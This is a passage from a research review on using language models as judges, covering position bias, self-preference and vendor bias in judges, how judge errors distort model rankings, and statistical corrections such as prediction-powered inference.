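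A judge's verdicts can also be more stable when it explains first. When Soumik combined swapping with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria, Claude Sonnet 4 ended with ties on 12.5% of MT-Bench pairs, compared with 32.8% for swapping alone.

### Long reasoning traces

The most direct evidence on long traces comes from *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026). A judge compared 600 pairs of traces averaging about 10,000 characters each. Each pair had one trace from a newly trained model and one from a baseline, shown in random order. The judge favoured the trace shown second, but the trained model still came out ahead after a correction for this. The judge did not generally prefer the longer trace. Position bias can therefore affect comparisons of full traces, but this result covers only one judge and one pair of models.

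The proposals in *Tampered ML* are shorter and are not reasoning traces, but judging them also requires checking whether an argument holds. Several judges reasoned for longer and reported less confidence when the sound proposal came second, even on pairs they got right in both orders.

Order effects could be larger when a judge reads many traces at once. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system for solving visual puzzles like those in ConceptARC. The system generates up to 29 attempts at each puzzle and puts all their traces into one prompt of roughly 30,000 to 80,000 tokens (word fragments). A judge then picks the two most promising solutions. On the public puzzles, this method solved seven more test cases than choosing the most common answer.

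The system runs the judge three times and combines the results, but the traces appear in the same order each time, so combining the runs can't cancel a position bias. Land suggests shuffling the traces between runs but did not test it. Shuffling would add almost no compute, since the judge already runs three times, and it would show how often the judge's choice depends on the order.

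## Do judges favour models from their own vendor?

If a judge gives the highest grade to a model from its own vendor, the judge may be biased or the model may be the best. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own output higher than its quality warrants, and vendor bias is the same tendency towards other models from its vendor. Most of the evidence comes from chat answers, medical advice and other outputs that are not reasoning traces. The main exception is a test by Gonzalez and colleagues on university proofs.

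### Separating bias from quality

The simplest test counts how often a judge prefers its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer medical questions and then rank all eight answers. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above a competitor's in 99.4% of comparisons, while Qwen3.8-27B did so in 18.8%. These win rates mostly reflect the quality of the answers rather than bias, since the other judges also ranked Claude's answers near the top and Qwen's near the bottom.

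A better design has several judges grade the same outputs. Suppose judge A gives its own model's traces an average of 8 and a rival's traces 6. If the other judges give them 7 and 5, judge A scores both models a point higher and shows no preference. If the others give 7 and 6, judge A's gap is two points and theirs is one, and the extra point is a sign of bias.

A judge that scores its own vendor's models higher than other judges do may be biased, or it may be right and the others wrong. Telling which requires human grades or answers that can be checked. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with verifiable answers and found that stronger models preferred their own answers more, but much of this preference was correct. Judges were most likely to favour their own wrong answers on questions they were bad at answering.

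Even those errors may not be self-preference. A judge that can't tell which of two answers is right will sometimes pick the wrong one, whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore measured how judges chose when neither answer was their own, and used this as the baseline. In reproductions of four well-known papers, the judges' uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured, and half the results were no longer statistically significant.

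### Vendor bias in a panel of four judges

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open-weight models from 2024. Each family answered 194 chat prompts. One judge from each family compared every pair of answers in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgements. No judge graded its own output, so the test measures vendor bias rather than self-preference.

A family scored 1 if it won in both orders, 0 if it lost in both and 0.5 if the two verdicts conflicted. The table shows average scores, some of them calculated from the published figures.

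| Family | Score from its own judge | Its judge's average score for the other families | Score from the other three judges | Gap between families, same judge | Gap between judges, same family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.544 | +0.160 | +0.076 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.486 | 0.459 | +0.057 | +0.084 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.486 | 0.509 | +0.056 | +0.034 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.501 | 0.421 | −0.004 | +0.076 |

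On average, a model family scored 6.7 percentage points higher with its own judge than with the other judges (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4). Comparing judges on the same family removes differences in answer quality, and by this measure Qwen and Yi are equally biased. Comparing families within one judge makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi look neutral, but that gap mostly reflects quality, since it has a correlation of 0.95 with the strength of the family's answers.

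Controlling for quality did not reduce the effect. An answer's odds of winning were 31% higher when its model came from the judge's family, and 35% higher after controls for strength, length, similarity of style and other factors. Two people also compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them, and adding their verdicts to the analysis left the effect almost unchanged. This check is fairly weak, because the two people agreed on only 266 of the pairs.

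The size of the effect is less certain. It falls to 3.7 points without the Qwen judge. The judges also had a severe position bias, and swapping the order changed 55.4% of verdicts. Each conflicting pair counts as 0.5, whatever preference the judge had. Among pairs with consistent verdicts, the effect was 21.1 points, but this isn't a corrected estimate because those pairs come disproportionately from the more stable judges.

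#### Familiar text

A language model assigns a probability to each successive word fragment in a text. Awuni and colleagues recorded the probabilities each judge assigned to the fragments in the first 400 characters of every answer. Fragments written by models from the judge's own family were, on average, about twice as probable as those written by other models.

Judges also tended to prefer the answer to which they assigned a higher probability. Controlling for this reduced the same-family advantage from about 35% higher odds to 12% (from 0.299 to 0.116 in log-odds, a 61% drop). The remaining advantage was still statistically significant.

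This doesn't show that familiarity causes 61% of the bias. Models in a family may share a standard for good answers, which would make their text both more predictable and more appealing to a judge from that family. Awuni and colleagues suggest testing the cause directly by changing how predictable a text is while keeping its quality fixed.

### Self-preference in medical answers

Ansari and colleagues had eight newer models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answer 620 questions from practising US physicians. Each model then scored all eight answers to each question on five criteria and ranked them, without being told which model wrote each one.

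The main measure, rank bias, is the average rank the other seven judges gave an answer minus the rank given by the model that wrote it. Score bias is the judge's score for its own answer minus the other judges' average score, where scores run from 0 to 5. The average ranks in the table are calculated from the published results.

| Judge | Own answer's rank from itself | Own answer's rank from others | Rank bias | Score bias | Win rate |
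|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
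| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The three measures give different results for which judges are most biased, and each has a flaw. The win rate is affected by the quality of the answers, and score bias is affected by how strict the judge is in general. For example, GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges gave them, yet ranked them above nearly all the others, probably because it scored the competing answers even more harshly.

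Rank bias avoids both problems, but it is limited by how highly the other judges already rank a model's answers. They placed Claude Opus 5's answers second on average, so Claude Opus 5 could raise its own answers by only about one place, and it did. GPT-5.6 Sol had room to raise its own by almost four places, so the two models' rank biases can't fairly be compared.

Ansari and colleagues also report that judges ranked answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. They caution that this average includes each model's ranking of its own answer, so it can't separate vendor bias from self-preference. The size of the average suggests that vendor bias contributed, though. Half of the rankings in it are of a sibling model's answers, so if judges had no preference for sibling models, it should be about half the self-preference effect, or 0.6 places.

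The study lacks a check against physicians, whose review was still incomplete. If GPT-5.6 Sol's answers deserve to rank second, the other judges are wrong. Whichever judges are right, the result shows that the choice of judge can change the ranking a great deal.

### Telling a judge whose work it is

Hiding the models' names made little difference to self-preference in the medical study. When Ansari and colleagues labelled every answer with its model's name, it fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15.

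Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found a clearer effect with a different kind of label. To remove any trace of writing style, they had each of ten models pick 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 pre-written sentences. The same models then scored these selections from 1 to 7 on criteria such as originality and coherence.

Without labels, seven of the ten judges scored their own selections higher than others'. After controls for each judge's strictness and each selection's quality, the average advantage was 0.18 points. It dropped to zero when Chae and colleagues excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score. They also found no significant average effect when they kept all ten judges but let the size of the bias vary. However, the bias varied considerably between judges, so an average of zero doesn't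 mean each judge was neutral.

The labelled test used pairs of selections that a judge had already scored about equally. Judges gave a selection 0.43 points more when the prompt called it "your own selection" than when it attributed it to "another language model". The label had this effect whether or not it was true. Six judges both raised their scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised its scores, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them.

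The labels may explain why the two studies differ, because a model doesn't necessarily recognise its own product name, whereas "your own" is unambiguous. Chae and colleagues repeated the test on research proposals. Judges again gave higher overall scores to work labelled as their own, by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, but slightly lower scores for feasibility. The study did not test reasoning with verifiable answers, but the result is still a good reason for caution in systems that ask a model to check "your previous solution".

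### Small effects on proofs

Gonzalez and colleagues had expert grades for every proof, so they could test whether a judge scored its own family's proofs higher than their quality justified. They also adjusted for how strict each judge was and how difficult each proof was to grade. On the 0-to-1 scale, the same-family effects were −0.014 for DeepSeek, −0.009 for GPT, −0.002 for Claude and +0.033 for Gemini.

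Gonzalez and colleagues call all four effects negligible, which is reasonable for the first three. Gemini's effect is statistically significant and about as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's overall tendency to overmark, which was 0.035. Gemini 3.0 Pro was also the only model that both wrote and graded proofs, since the other three families used different models for each. The results therefore suggest a little self-preference in one model and no vendor bias in three families. In tests on olympiad solutions, Pandit and colleagues also found that two models were more likely to pass correct steps they had written themselves.

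Other studies found little or no bias on tasks that aren't reasoning. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared judges with human scores and with other judges, and its largest family effect was 0.035 standard deviations. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), three judges assessed whether AI agents had acted safely. Replacing the judge from an agent's own vendor changed the share of safe verdicts by at most 2.0 percentage points, and none of the changes was significant. However, the other two judges stayed the same, which limited how much one judge's bias could affect the verdict.

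#### A mixed result on child safety

*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to 500 prompts that involve risks to children. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 graded the responses, including their own. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues first compared the failure rates each judge gave each model and saw no strong sign of self-preference.

That comparison has the same weakness as comparing families within one judge. The models' failure rates ranged from 2% to 58%, and differences that large can easily hide a modest bias. A second analysis, which adjusted for each judge's strictness and each model's failure rate, found that the odds of a judge calling a response unacceptable were about 30% lower when the judge had written it. Most differences between models were much larger than this bias, so it did not substantially change how they compared.

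### Why the findings differ

Much of the apparent conflict between the medical and proof studies comes from their different measures. Forced ranking magnifies small differences in score, so a small preference can move an answer past several others with similar scores. In the medical study, the five models in the middle were spread over 1.25 places in the ranking, but their average total scores ranged only from 20.4 to 21.7 out of 25.

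Averaging the eight judges' score biases cancels out their differences in strictness and gives a self-preference of 0.17 points on the five-point scale, or 3.4% of its range. Gemini's effect on proofs was 3.3% of the proof scale's range. The two scales aren't equivalent, but on this more comparable measure the medical study's self-preference no longer looks much larger.

The task probably matters too, especially for vendor bias. A judge of proofs has to decide whether each proof works, while a judge of medical or chat answers has to decide how much detail to reward and what tone is suitable. Models from the same vendor may share preferences about detail and tone. Judges often pass flawed proofs, but these errors don't seem to favour models from their own vendor.

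A rubric with general criteria does little to prevent self-preference. When Ansari and colleagues removed theirs for 100 questions, self-preference hardly changed, at 1.26 places. The rubrics for the proofs were far more specific and may have left judges less room to apply their own preferences. No study has tested for vendor bias by grading the same proofs with and without such a rubric.

Stronger judges aren't reliably less biased. GPT-5.6 Sol is far more capable than the weak 2024 judges that Awuni and colleagues tested, yet it had the largest rank bias in the medical study. Strength probably helps when a judge can use it to check the answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that letting judges reason at length before the verdict reduced their preference for their own wrong answers.

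### Possible causes

The familiarity explanation has the most direct support, from the probabilities that Awuni and colleagues recorded, but the story experiment counts somewhat against it. Each model had recognisable habits in its selections, and a simple classifier could identify the right model out of ten about half the time. Judges should therefore have found their own selections familiar, yet they showed no overall preference for them. Judges may respond more to familiar wording than to familiar ideas.

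Shared style is harder to separate from familiarity. Awuni and colleagues found that a general measure of text similarity did not predict judges' preferences, but the measure did not capture details such as headings, lists and hedging. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) found that all 12 models favoured their own image captions after adjustments for quality and strictness. Some related models also favoured one another's captions, which the researchers tentatively attribute to shared components and training data.

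For reasoning, shared errors are the greater worry. If a judge and the model it grades come from one vendor and both treat a false lemma as true, the judge will pass a proof that uses it, even if the proof's style is unfamiliar. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) gives indirect evidence from factual questions with misleading cues, such as a false claim that most people chose a particular answer. A second model from the judge's own family corrected only a fraction of the resulting errors, and the best checker from another family varied with the type of cue.

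The proof results give little sign that models from the same vendor share errors that other vendors' models don't make. If such errors were common, judges should have graded proofs from their own family higher than the experts did, but judges from three of the four families did not. Models from all vendors may still share some errors, which can't be found by comparing judges with one another.

### Remedies and their costs

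The safest option is a judge whose vendor has no model in the comparison. *Poli-Bias* (2026) used Claude to grade responses about political conflicts and tested no other Anthropic models. It then had GLM-4.7, from another vendor, rescore everything, and the rankings were consistent. However, the best judge may come from a vendor whose models the tester wants to include.

Testers can also keep the judge but discard its grades for its own vendor's models, though this can introduce a new unfairness. Suppose judge A gives every model 0.2 points more than judge B does. Most models receive the average of the two grades, but a model from A's vendor receives only B's grade, which is 0.1 points lower than its average would have been. To avoid this, testers have to correct for differences in the judges' strictness before averaging, or grade every model with judges from vendors outside the comparison.

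Panels that mix judges from different vendors reduce the bias but don't remove it. If a panel has four judges and the bias matches the average that Awuni and colleagues found, a model with one judge from its own family would gain about 1.7 points over a model with none. Giving every vendor one judge helps, but some judges favour their own family more strongly than others do, and smaller developers may have no suitable judge to contribute. Koyama and colleagues used a statistical model to choose and weight the panel's members, which reduced the bias on image captions.

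Equal votes can also give weak judges too much influence. In CAREBench, the panel that agreed best with human graders gave 70% of the weight to Claude Opus 4.6 and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.55. Equal weights reduced kappa to 0.50. But the more accurate panel relied mostly on a judge that was grading itself and another Anthropic model.

A tester who adjusts scores statistically can keep every judge. The adjustment requires each judge to grade outputs from several vendors, and preferably some human grades, since a panel's average only approximates quality. Having four judges grade every trace requires four times as many calls as having one. The adjustment corrects a model's average score, so it can't show whether bias changed the verdict on a particular proof.

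## How do judge errors change model rankings?

Benchmarks often rank models by the share of their traces that a judge passes. How much the judge's errors distort that ranking depends largely on whether they are equally common for every model.

### From error rates to pass rates

Take a sound trace as the positive case, and let t be the share of a model's traces that are sound. The judge passes a share q₁ of the sound traces (its sensitivity) and rejects a share q₀ of the flawed ones (its specificity), so its leniency rate is 1 − q₀. The pass rate p adds the sound traces that the judge passes to the flawed ones that it passes:

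p = q₁t + (1 − q₀)(1 − t)

Collecting the terms in t gives

p = (1 − q₀) + Jt, where J = q₀ + q₁ − 1

Youden's J is the judge's pass rate on sound traces minus its pass rate on flawed ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes both kinds equally often. It equals 2 × balanced accuracy − 1.

The table uses a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9.

| Model | Sound traces | Judge's specificity | Pass rate |
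|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.7 | 66% |
| B | 50% | 0.7 | 60% |
| B, with a more lenient judge | 50% | 0.5 | 70% |

In the first two rows, the judge makes errors at the same rates for both models and J is 0.6. Model A still leads, but by 6 points instead of 10. A tester would need about 2.6 times as many traces as with a perfect judge to be equally sure that A is better.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* points out that the same judge overrates weak models and underrates strong ones. Here, the switch happens when 75% of a model's traces are sound. The judge would give a model with 20% sound traces a pass rate of 42%, and one with 95% a pass rate of 87%.

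In the last row, the judge is more lenient towards B, and the order reverses. The two models would tie if the judge's leniency rate towards B were 42% instead of 30%, or if it passed only 80% of A's sound traces. Unequal errors therefore harm a ranking more than equal errors, which shrink the gaps but preserve the order as long as J is positive.

A judge's error rates can differ between models even if it has no vendor bias, because models make different kinds of mistake. Suppose a judge rejects 90% of flawed traces with a false step but only 30% of those with a missing step. Two models each produce 50% sound traces. Of the first model's flawed traces, 80% have a false step and 20% have a missing step, and the second model's proportions are the reverse. If the judge passes 90% of sound traces, it passes 56% of the first model's traces overall and 74% of the second's.

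The judges in Yeadon and colleagues' physics test would be more lenient towards a model whose bad reasoning more often reaches the right answer.

### Ranking five real models

Gonzalez and colleagues collected expert grades for university proofs written by five models, and these grades also give a human ranking of the models. The table compares the experts' pass rates with those two judges would report if each judge's overall error rates applied to all five models. The judge columns are calculated from the formula above and each judge's published error rates.

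| Solver | Experts | GPT-5.2 Pro, with equal errors | Llama 4 Maverick, with equal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 86.4% | 84% | 94% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 76.8% | 79% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.2% | 73% | 90% |
| o3-deep-research | 64.0% | 72% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 45.2% | 62% | 85% |

If each judge had the same error rates for every solver, both would rank the solvers in the same order as the experts. But the 41-point gap between the best and worst solvers would shrink to 22 points with GPT-5.2 Pro, whose J is 0.53, and to 9 with Llama 4 Maverick, whose J is 0.23.

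The gap between models shrank similarly in the judges' actual scores. On the 0-to-1 scale, experts gave Gemini 3.0 Pro an average of 0.906 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 an average of 0.792, a gap of 0.114. The judges gave them 0.957 and 0.883, a gap of 0.074. With the stricter rubric, the judges' gap fell further, to 0.060, because Gemini's score dropped more than Claude's.

Unequal leniency would change some places in the ranking more easily than others. GPT-5.2 Pro passes 38% of flawed proofs overall. It would have to pass about 55% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's flawed proofs to bring Claude level with GPT-5 Pro, but only about 41% of o3-deep-research's flawed proofs to bring o3 level with Claude. A three-point difference is quite plausible, since the two models failed in different subjects. In graph theory, experts passed 16% of Claude's proofs and 42% of o3's, while in number theory they passed 76%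 of Claude's and 60% of o3's.

Even the experts' own grades rank those two models differently depending on the measure. Claude had six more passing proofs than o3, but o3 had the higher average score, 0.807 to 0.792, because Claude earned less partial credit on the proofs that failed. A judge that ranks o3 third could therefore be wrong about pass rates but right about average scores.

A judge's overall pass rate is a poor guide to how well it ranks models. DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was the closest to the experts', but its J of 0.48 is lower than GPT-5.2 Pro's, so it would separate the solvers slightly less well. Gonzalez and colleagues recommend combining several judges, because a model's apparent ability can change greatly with the choice of judge. Combining these seven judges would not remove their shared leniency, since all of them passed more proofs than the experts did.

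### Correcting the pass rate

If the error rates are known, the formula for the pass rate can be solved for the true share of sound traces:

t = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, this correction converts the observed 66% and 60% back to 60% and 50%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* takes it from the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a 1978 method for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

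The error rates come from a calibration set of traces that both experts and the judge have graded. The share of expert-approved traces that the judge passes estimates q₁, and the share of expert-failed traces that it rejects estimates q₀. These estimates can be very imprecise. In the first section's example, the judge caught 12 of 20 flawed traces, so the estimate of q₀ is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 39% to 78%.

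The uncertainty in the corrected share combines three sources:

Var(t) ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + t²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

Here n is the number of traces that only the judge has graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of flawed and sound traces in the calibration set. Running the judge on more traces reduces only the first term, because reducing the other two requires more human labels.

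The correction is fragile because it divides by J, the difference between the judge's pass rates on sound and flawed traces. When J is 0.6, an error of one percentage point in the overall pass rate changes the corrected share of sound traces by 1.7 points. When J is 0.1, the same error changes it by 10 points. When J is 0, the judge passes sound and flawed traces equally often, so its pass rate doesn't depend on the true share, t, and the formula divides by zero.

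Testers can narrow the interval by choosing how many flawed and how many sound traces to label. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* proposes labelling a small pilot set first, perhaps ten traces of each kind, then using the estimated error rates to divide up the remaining labels. For a weak model, most should go to flawed traces, because the leniency rate affects its score most. But testers don't know which traces are flawed until they label them. If they used the judge's verdicts to find flawed traces, the ones the judge rejected would be overrepresented, which would distort the estimates.

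### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference instead uses the human labels to measure how far the judge's average is above or below the experts' average on the labelled traces, then subtracts that difference from the judge's average on the rest. For example, if the judge passes 67% of the labelled traces and experts pass 61%, the judge is 6 points too high. If the judge passes 66% of the remaining traces, the corrected estimate is 60%.

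A tuned version, PPI++, starts from the experts' average and adds only part of the judge's information:

t = (experts' average on labelled traces) + λ × (judge's average on the rest − judge's average on labelled traces)

Setting λ to 1 gives the basic method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value depends on how informative the judge is. With λ = 0.5, the estimate in the example is 61 + 0.5 × (66 − 67), or 60.5%.

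*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods with the correction. The table applies the variance formulas to the judge from the first example and a model that produces sound traces 60% of the time. The judge grades 1,000 traces without human labels and 200 randomly chosen traces that have them.

| Method | Expected estimate | 95% margin |
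|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate, uncorrected | 66% | ±2.9 points |
| Human labels only | 60% | ±6.8 points |
| Correction from error rates | 60% | ±9.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 60% | ±6.5 points |
| Tuned version | 60% | ±5.6 points |

The uncorrected interval is the narrowest but by far the least reliable. It is centred six points too high, so it would contain the true value only about 2% of the time. Collecting more verdicts narrows the interval without correcting this error, so with 5,000 traces it would almost never contain the true value.

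In this example, the correction is less precise than averaging the 200 human labels alone. With a better judge, where q₀ and q₁ were both 0.95, the correction's margin would shrink to about ±4.8 points. The tuned method improves on human labels alone even with the weaker judge, but the gain is modest, equivalent to having about 290 labels instead of 200.

Chen and colleagues prove that the basic prediction-powered method has a smaller variance than the correction in large samples, and they find the same in simulations. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the tuned version is as precise as the best possible estimator in large samples. For marks on a scale, such as proofs scored out of seven, a more flexible method can do better by learning the average human mark for each mark the judge gives.

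An advantage of the correction is that the calibration set doesn't need the same share of flawed traces as the traces being graded. If half the labelled traces in the example were flawed, q₀ and q₁ would stay the same, so the correction would still give 60%. The judge's estimate would be 10 points too high on those labelled traces, so the basic prediction-powered method would reduce 66% to 56%. A tester who collects extra flawed traces therefore needs to use the correction or weight the labels to match the original mix.

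### Judging reasoning with the final answer removed

The correction also lets testers save labelling by estimating the error rates on one model's traces and reusing them for another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested how well this works on reasoning traces from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B for questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, received each trace without its final answer letter and graded whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient to reach the correct answer.

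One-third of the questions served as the calibration set. J ranged from 0.09 to 0.67 across two judges, two models and four subjects. The table shows Gemma 3's lead over Qwen in percentage points, estimated with Mistral Large, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Correction, Qwen's labels used for both | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
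| Correction, each model's own labels | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, the uncorrected scores put the wrong model ahead, and the correction with shared labels more than doubled the error. Mistral Large passed 98.8% of Qwen's right-answer traces but 74.6% of Gemma 3's, and J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma 3. Using Gemma 3's own labels removed the confidently wrong result, but J was so low that the interval was too wide to be useful. This version also needed twice as many labels as either the shared correction or the prediction-powered estimate in the table.

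The prediction-powered estimate had the right sign but was about 10 points too high, and its interval excluded the true lead. The cause may be an unlucky calibration set. The published error rates imply that Gemma 3 led by about 13 points on the labelled biology questions, compared with 4.8 on the others. When a judge is this weak, the tuned method relies mainly on the human labels, so their sampling error affects the estimate. The estimate from the second judge was similar, but it used the same labelled questions, so it is not independent confirmation.

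These results are stronger evidence about the statistics than about process grading, because the reference standard was whether the model chose the right letter. A judge that correctly failed bad reasoning behind a right answer was marked wrong. Both judges failed 25.4% of Gemma 3's right-answer traces in biology, which suggests that something about the traces caused the failures. Some may have contained so little reasoning that nothing supported the answer once the letter was removed, in which case the judges were right to fail them.

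A correct gap between two models is also weak evidence that their scores are correct. In law, Mistral Large's uncorrected scores were 72.3% for Gemma 3 and 69.8% for the other model, a lead of 2.5 points that nearly matched the true lead of 2.6. But the true accuracies were 33.4% and 30.8%. Because J was only 0.14 and 0.18, the lead would have shrunk to less than half a point if the judge's error rates had been the same for both models. The measured lead was nearly right only because the judge's errors happened to favour Gemma 3 by about enough to offset that shrinkage.

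### When correction fails

The biology result follows from a simple formula. If a tester corrects model A's score with error rates from model B, the error in the result, in large samples, is

[t × (A's q₁ − B's q₁) − (1 − t) × (A's q₀ − B's q₀)] / J

where t is A's true share of sound traces and J comes from B's labels. In the first example, the more lenient judge gave model B 70% and put it 4 points ahead of model A. Correcting both scores with A's error rates gives A 60% and B 66.7%, so B's false lead grows to 6.7 points. Dividing by J has enlarged the mistake along with the real signal.

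Fiedler found the same effect in simulations where J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other. The shared correction was more biased than the uncorrected comparison, and its intervals contained the true value less often. Prediction-powered intervals that used each model's own labels contained the true value close to the intended 95% of the time.

Labels from easier tasks can cause the same problem. Suppose a judge rejects 90% of flawed solutions to school problems but only 60% of flawed olympiad proofs, and passes 90% of sound work on both. If half of a model's olympiad proofs are sound, the judge passes 65%. Correcting this with the school error rates gives 69%, which is even further from the true 50%. Prediction-powered inference would fail here too, since the judge's average error on school problems differs from that on olympiad proofs.

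Both methods can still work when error rates vary from trace to trace. If the labelled traces are a random sample of the traces being graded, the average error rates are enough to estimate the model's average score. But those rates may no longer give an accurate estimate if the mix of flaws changes, for example because a new version of the model makes fewer arithmetic mistakes but skips more steps. The judge's average leniency then changes even though it treats each kind of flaw as before.

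Fiedler recommends reporting each model's J and the difference in J between models, both with intervals. A clearly nonzero difference is a good reason not to share labels, but an interval that includes zero doesn't show that sharing them is safe. In mathematics, the interval for the difference ran from −0.25 to +0.02, yet the shared correction still produced a clear lead that didn't exist. When two models are nearly tied, a difference in error rates too small to detect can still determine which one appears to win.

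### Ranking without human labels

Judge-aware ranking methods estimate each judge's reliability from the judges' verdicts alone, then give less weight to unreliable judges. Liu and colleagues' OSCAR does this for pairwise comparisons and also adjusts for position bias. The same idea is easier to understand with pass-or-fail verdicts.

If two judges were guessing independently, they would pass the same trace only as often as chance predicts. The amount by which they exceed this is the covariance of their verdicts. If their errors are independent once we know whether a trace is sound, the covariance is

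t(1 − t) × J₁ × J₂

Three judges give three such covariances, whose ratios show how the judges' J values compare. Suppose half the traces are sound and the judges have J values of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. The first two have a covariance of 0.09, and each has a covariance of 0.045 with the third. A tester who saw only the verdicts could work out that the third judge is half as good as the others at separating sound traces from flawed ones.

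The result depends on the errors being independent. If the first two judges tend to make the same mistakes, their covariance might rise from 0.09 to 0.14. The calculation would then rate each of them more than three times as high as the third judge, instead of twice as high. A ranking method that used these estimates would give the two judges with shared errors more influence. If all three judges pass every sound trace and the same 38% of flawed ones, they never disagree, and the method would rate all three as perfect.

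Judges from different vendors can still make the same errors, because some flaws are harder to spot. Among the seven judges that Gonzalez and colleagues tested, five had leniency rates between 38% and 46%. If their errors were independent, all five would pass the same flawed proof only about 1% of the time. Yet nearly every judge passed "proofs" of the same false statement in algebra. One problem can't show how much the judges' errors overlap in general, but these methods assume such cases are rare.

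The method also assumes that the judges are better than chance overall, because a panel that reliably passed flawed traces and failed sound ones would produce the same pattern of agreement. Unless the method estimates how each judge's reliability varies between models, it must also assume that each judge is equally reliable for every model. With enough overlapping verdicts, such estimates can show that one judge favours a model more than the other judges do, but if every judge favours that model for its fluent style, the verdicts look the same as if the model were better.

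## What makes a judge more accurate?

Statistical corrections work poorly when the judge is weak, so it is often better to improve the judge first. A tester can choose a better model, give it more information, change how it reasons before the verdict, combine several verdicts, or train it. Most of the controlled comparisons use olympiad proofs.

### The model and what it receives

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) reports the widest search for what makes a judge more accurate. Its dataset, ProofBench, contains 435 model-written proofs for 145 competition problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a marking scheme for each problem, and experts used it to mark the proofs from 0 to 7. Six models then graded the proofs with the reference solution, the marking scheme, both or neither. The table shows the average distance in points between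 the judge's mark and the experts'.

| Judge | Neither | Reference only | Scheme only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters far more than the context it is given, such as a marking scheme or reference solution, but their results only partly support this. Much of the spread between models comes from GPT-4o, the only one of the six that does not reason at length before answering. Each of the other five was more accurate with a marking scheme than o3 was with neither a scheme nor a reference solution. Adding the reference solution to the scheme clearly helped only o3, and it made Gemini and GPT-4o grade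 more generously.

The extra material helps a judge tell weak proofs from strong ones. Without it, o3 scored proofs worth 0 to 2 points an average of 1.7 points too high, and its scores for proofs worth 5 to 7 points were 0.8 points lower than with both documents.

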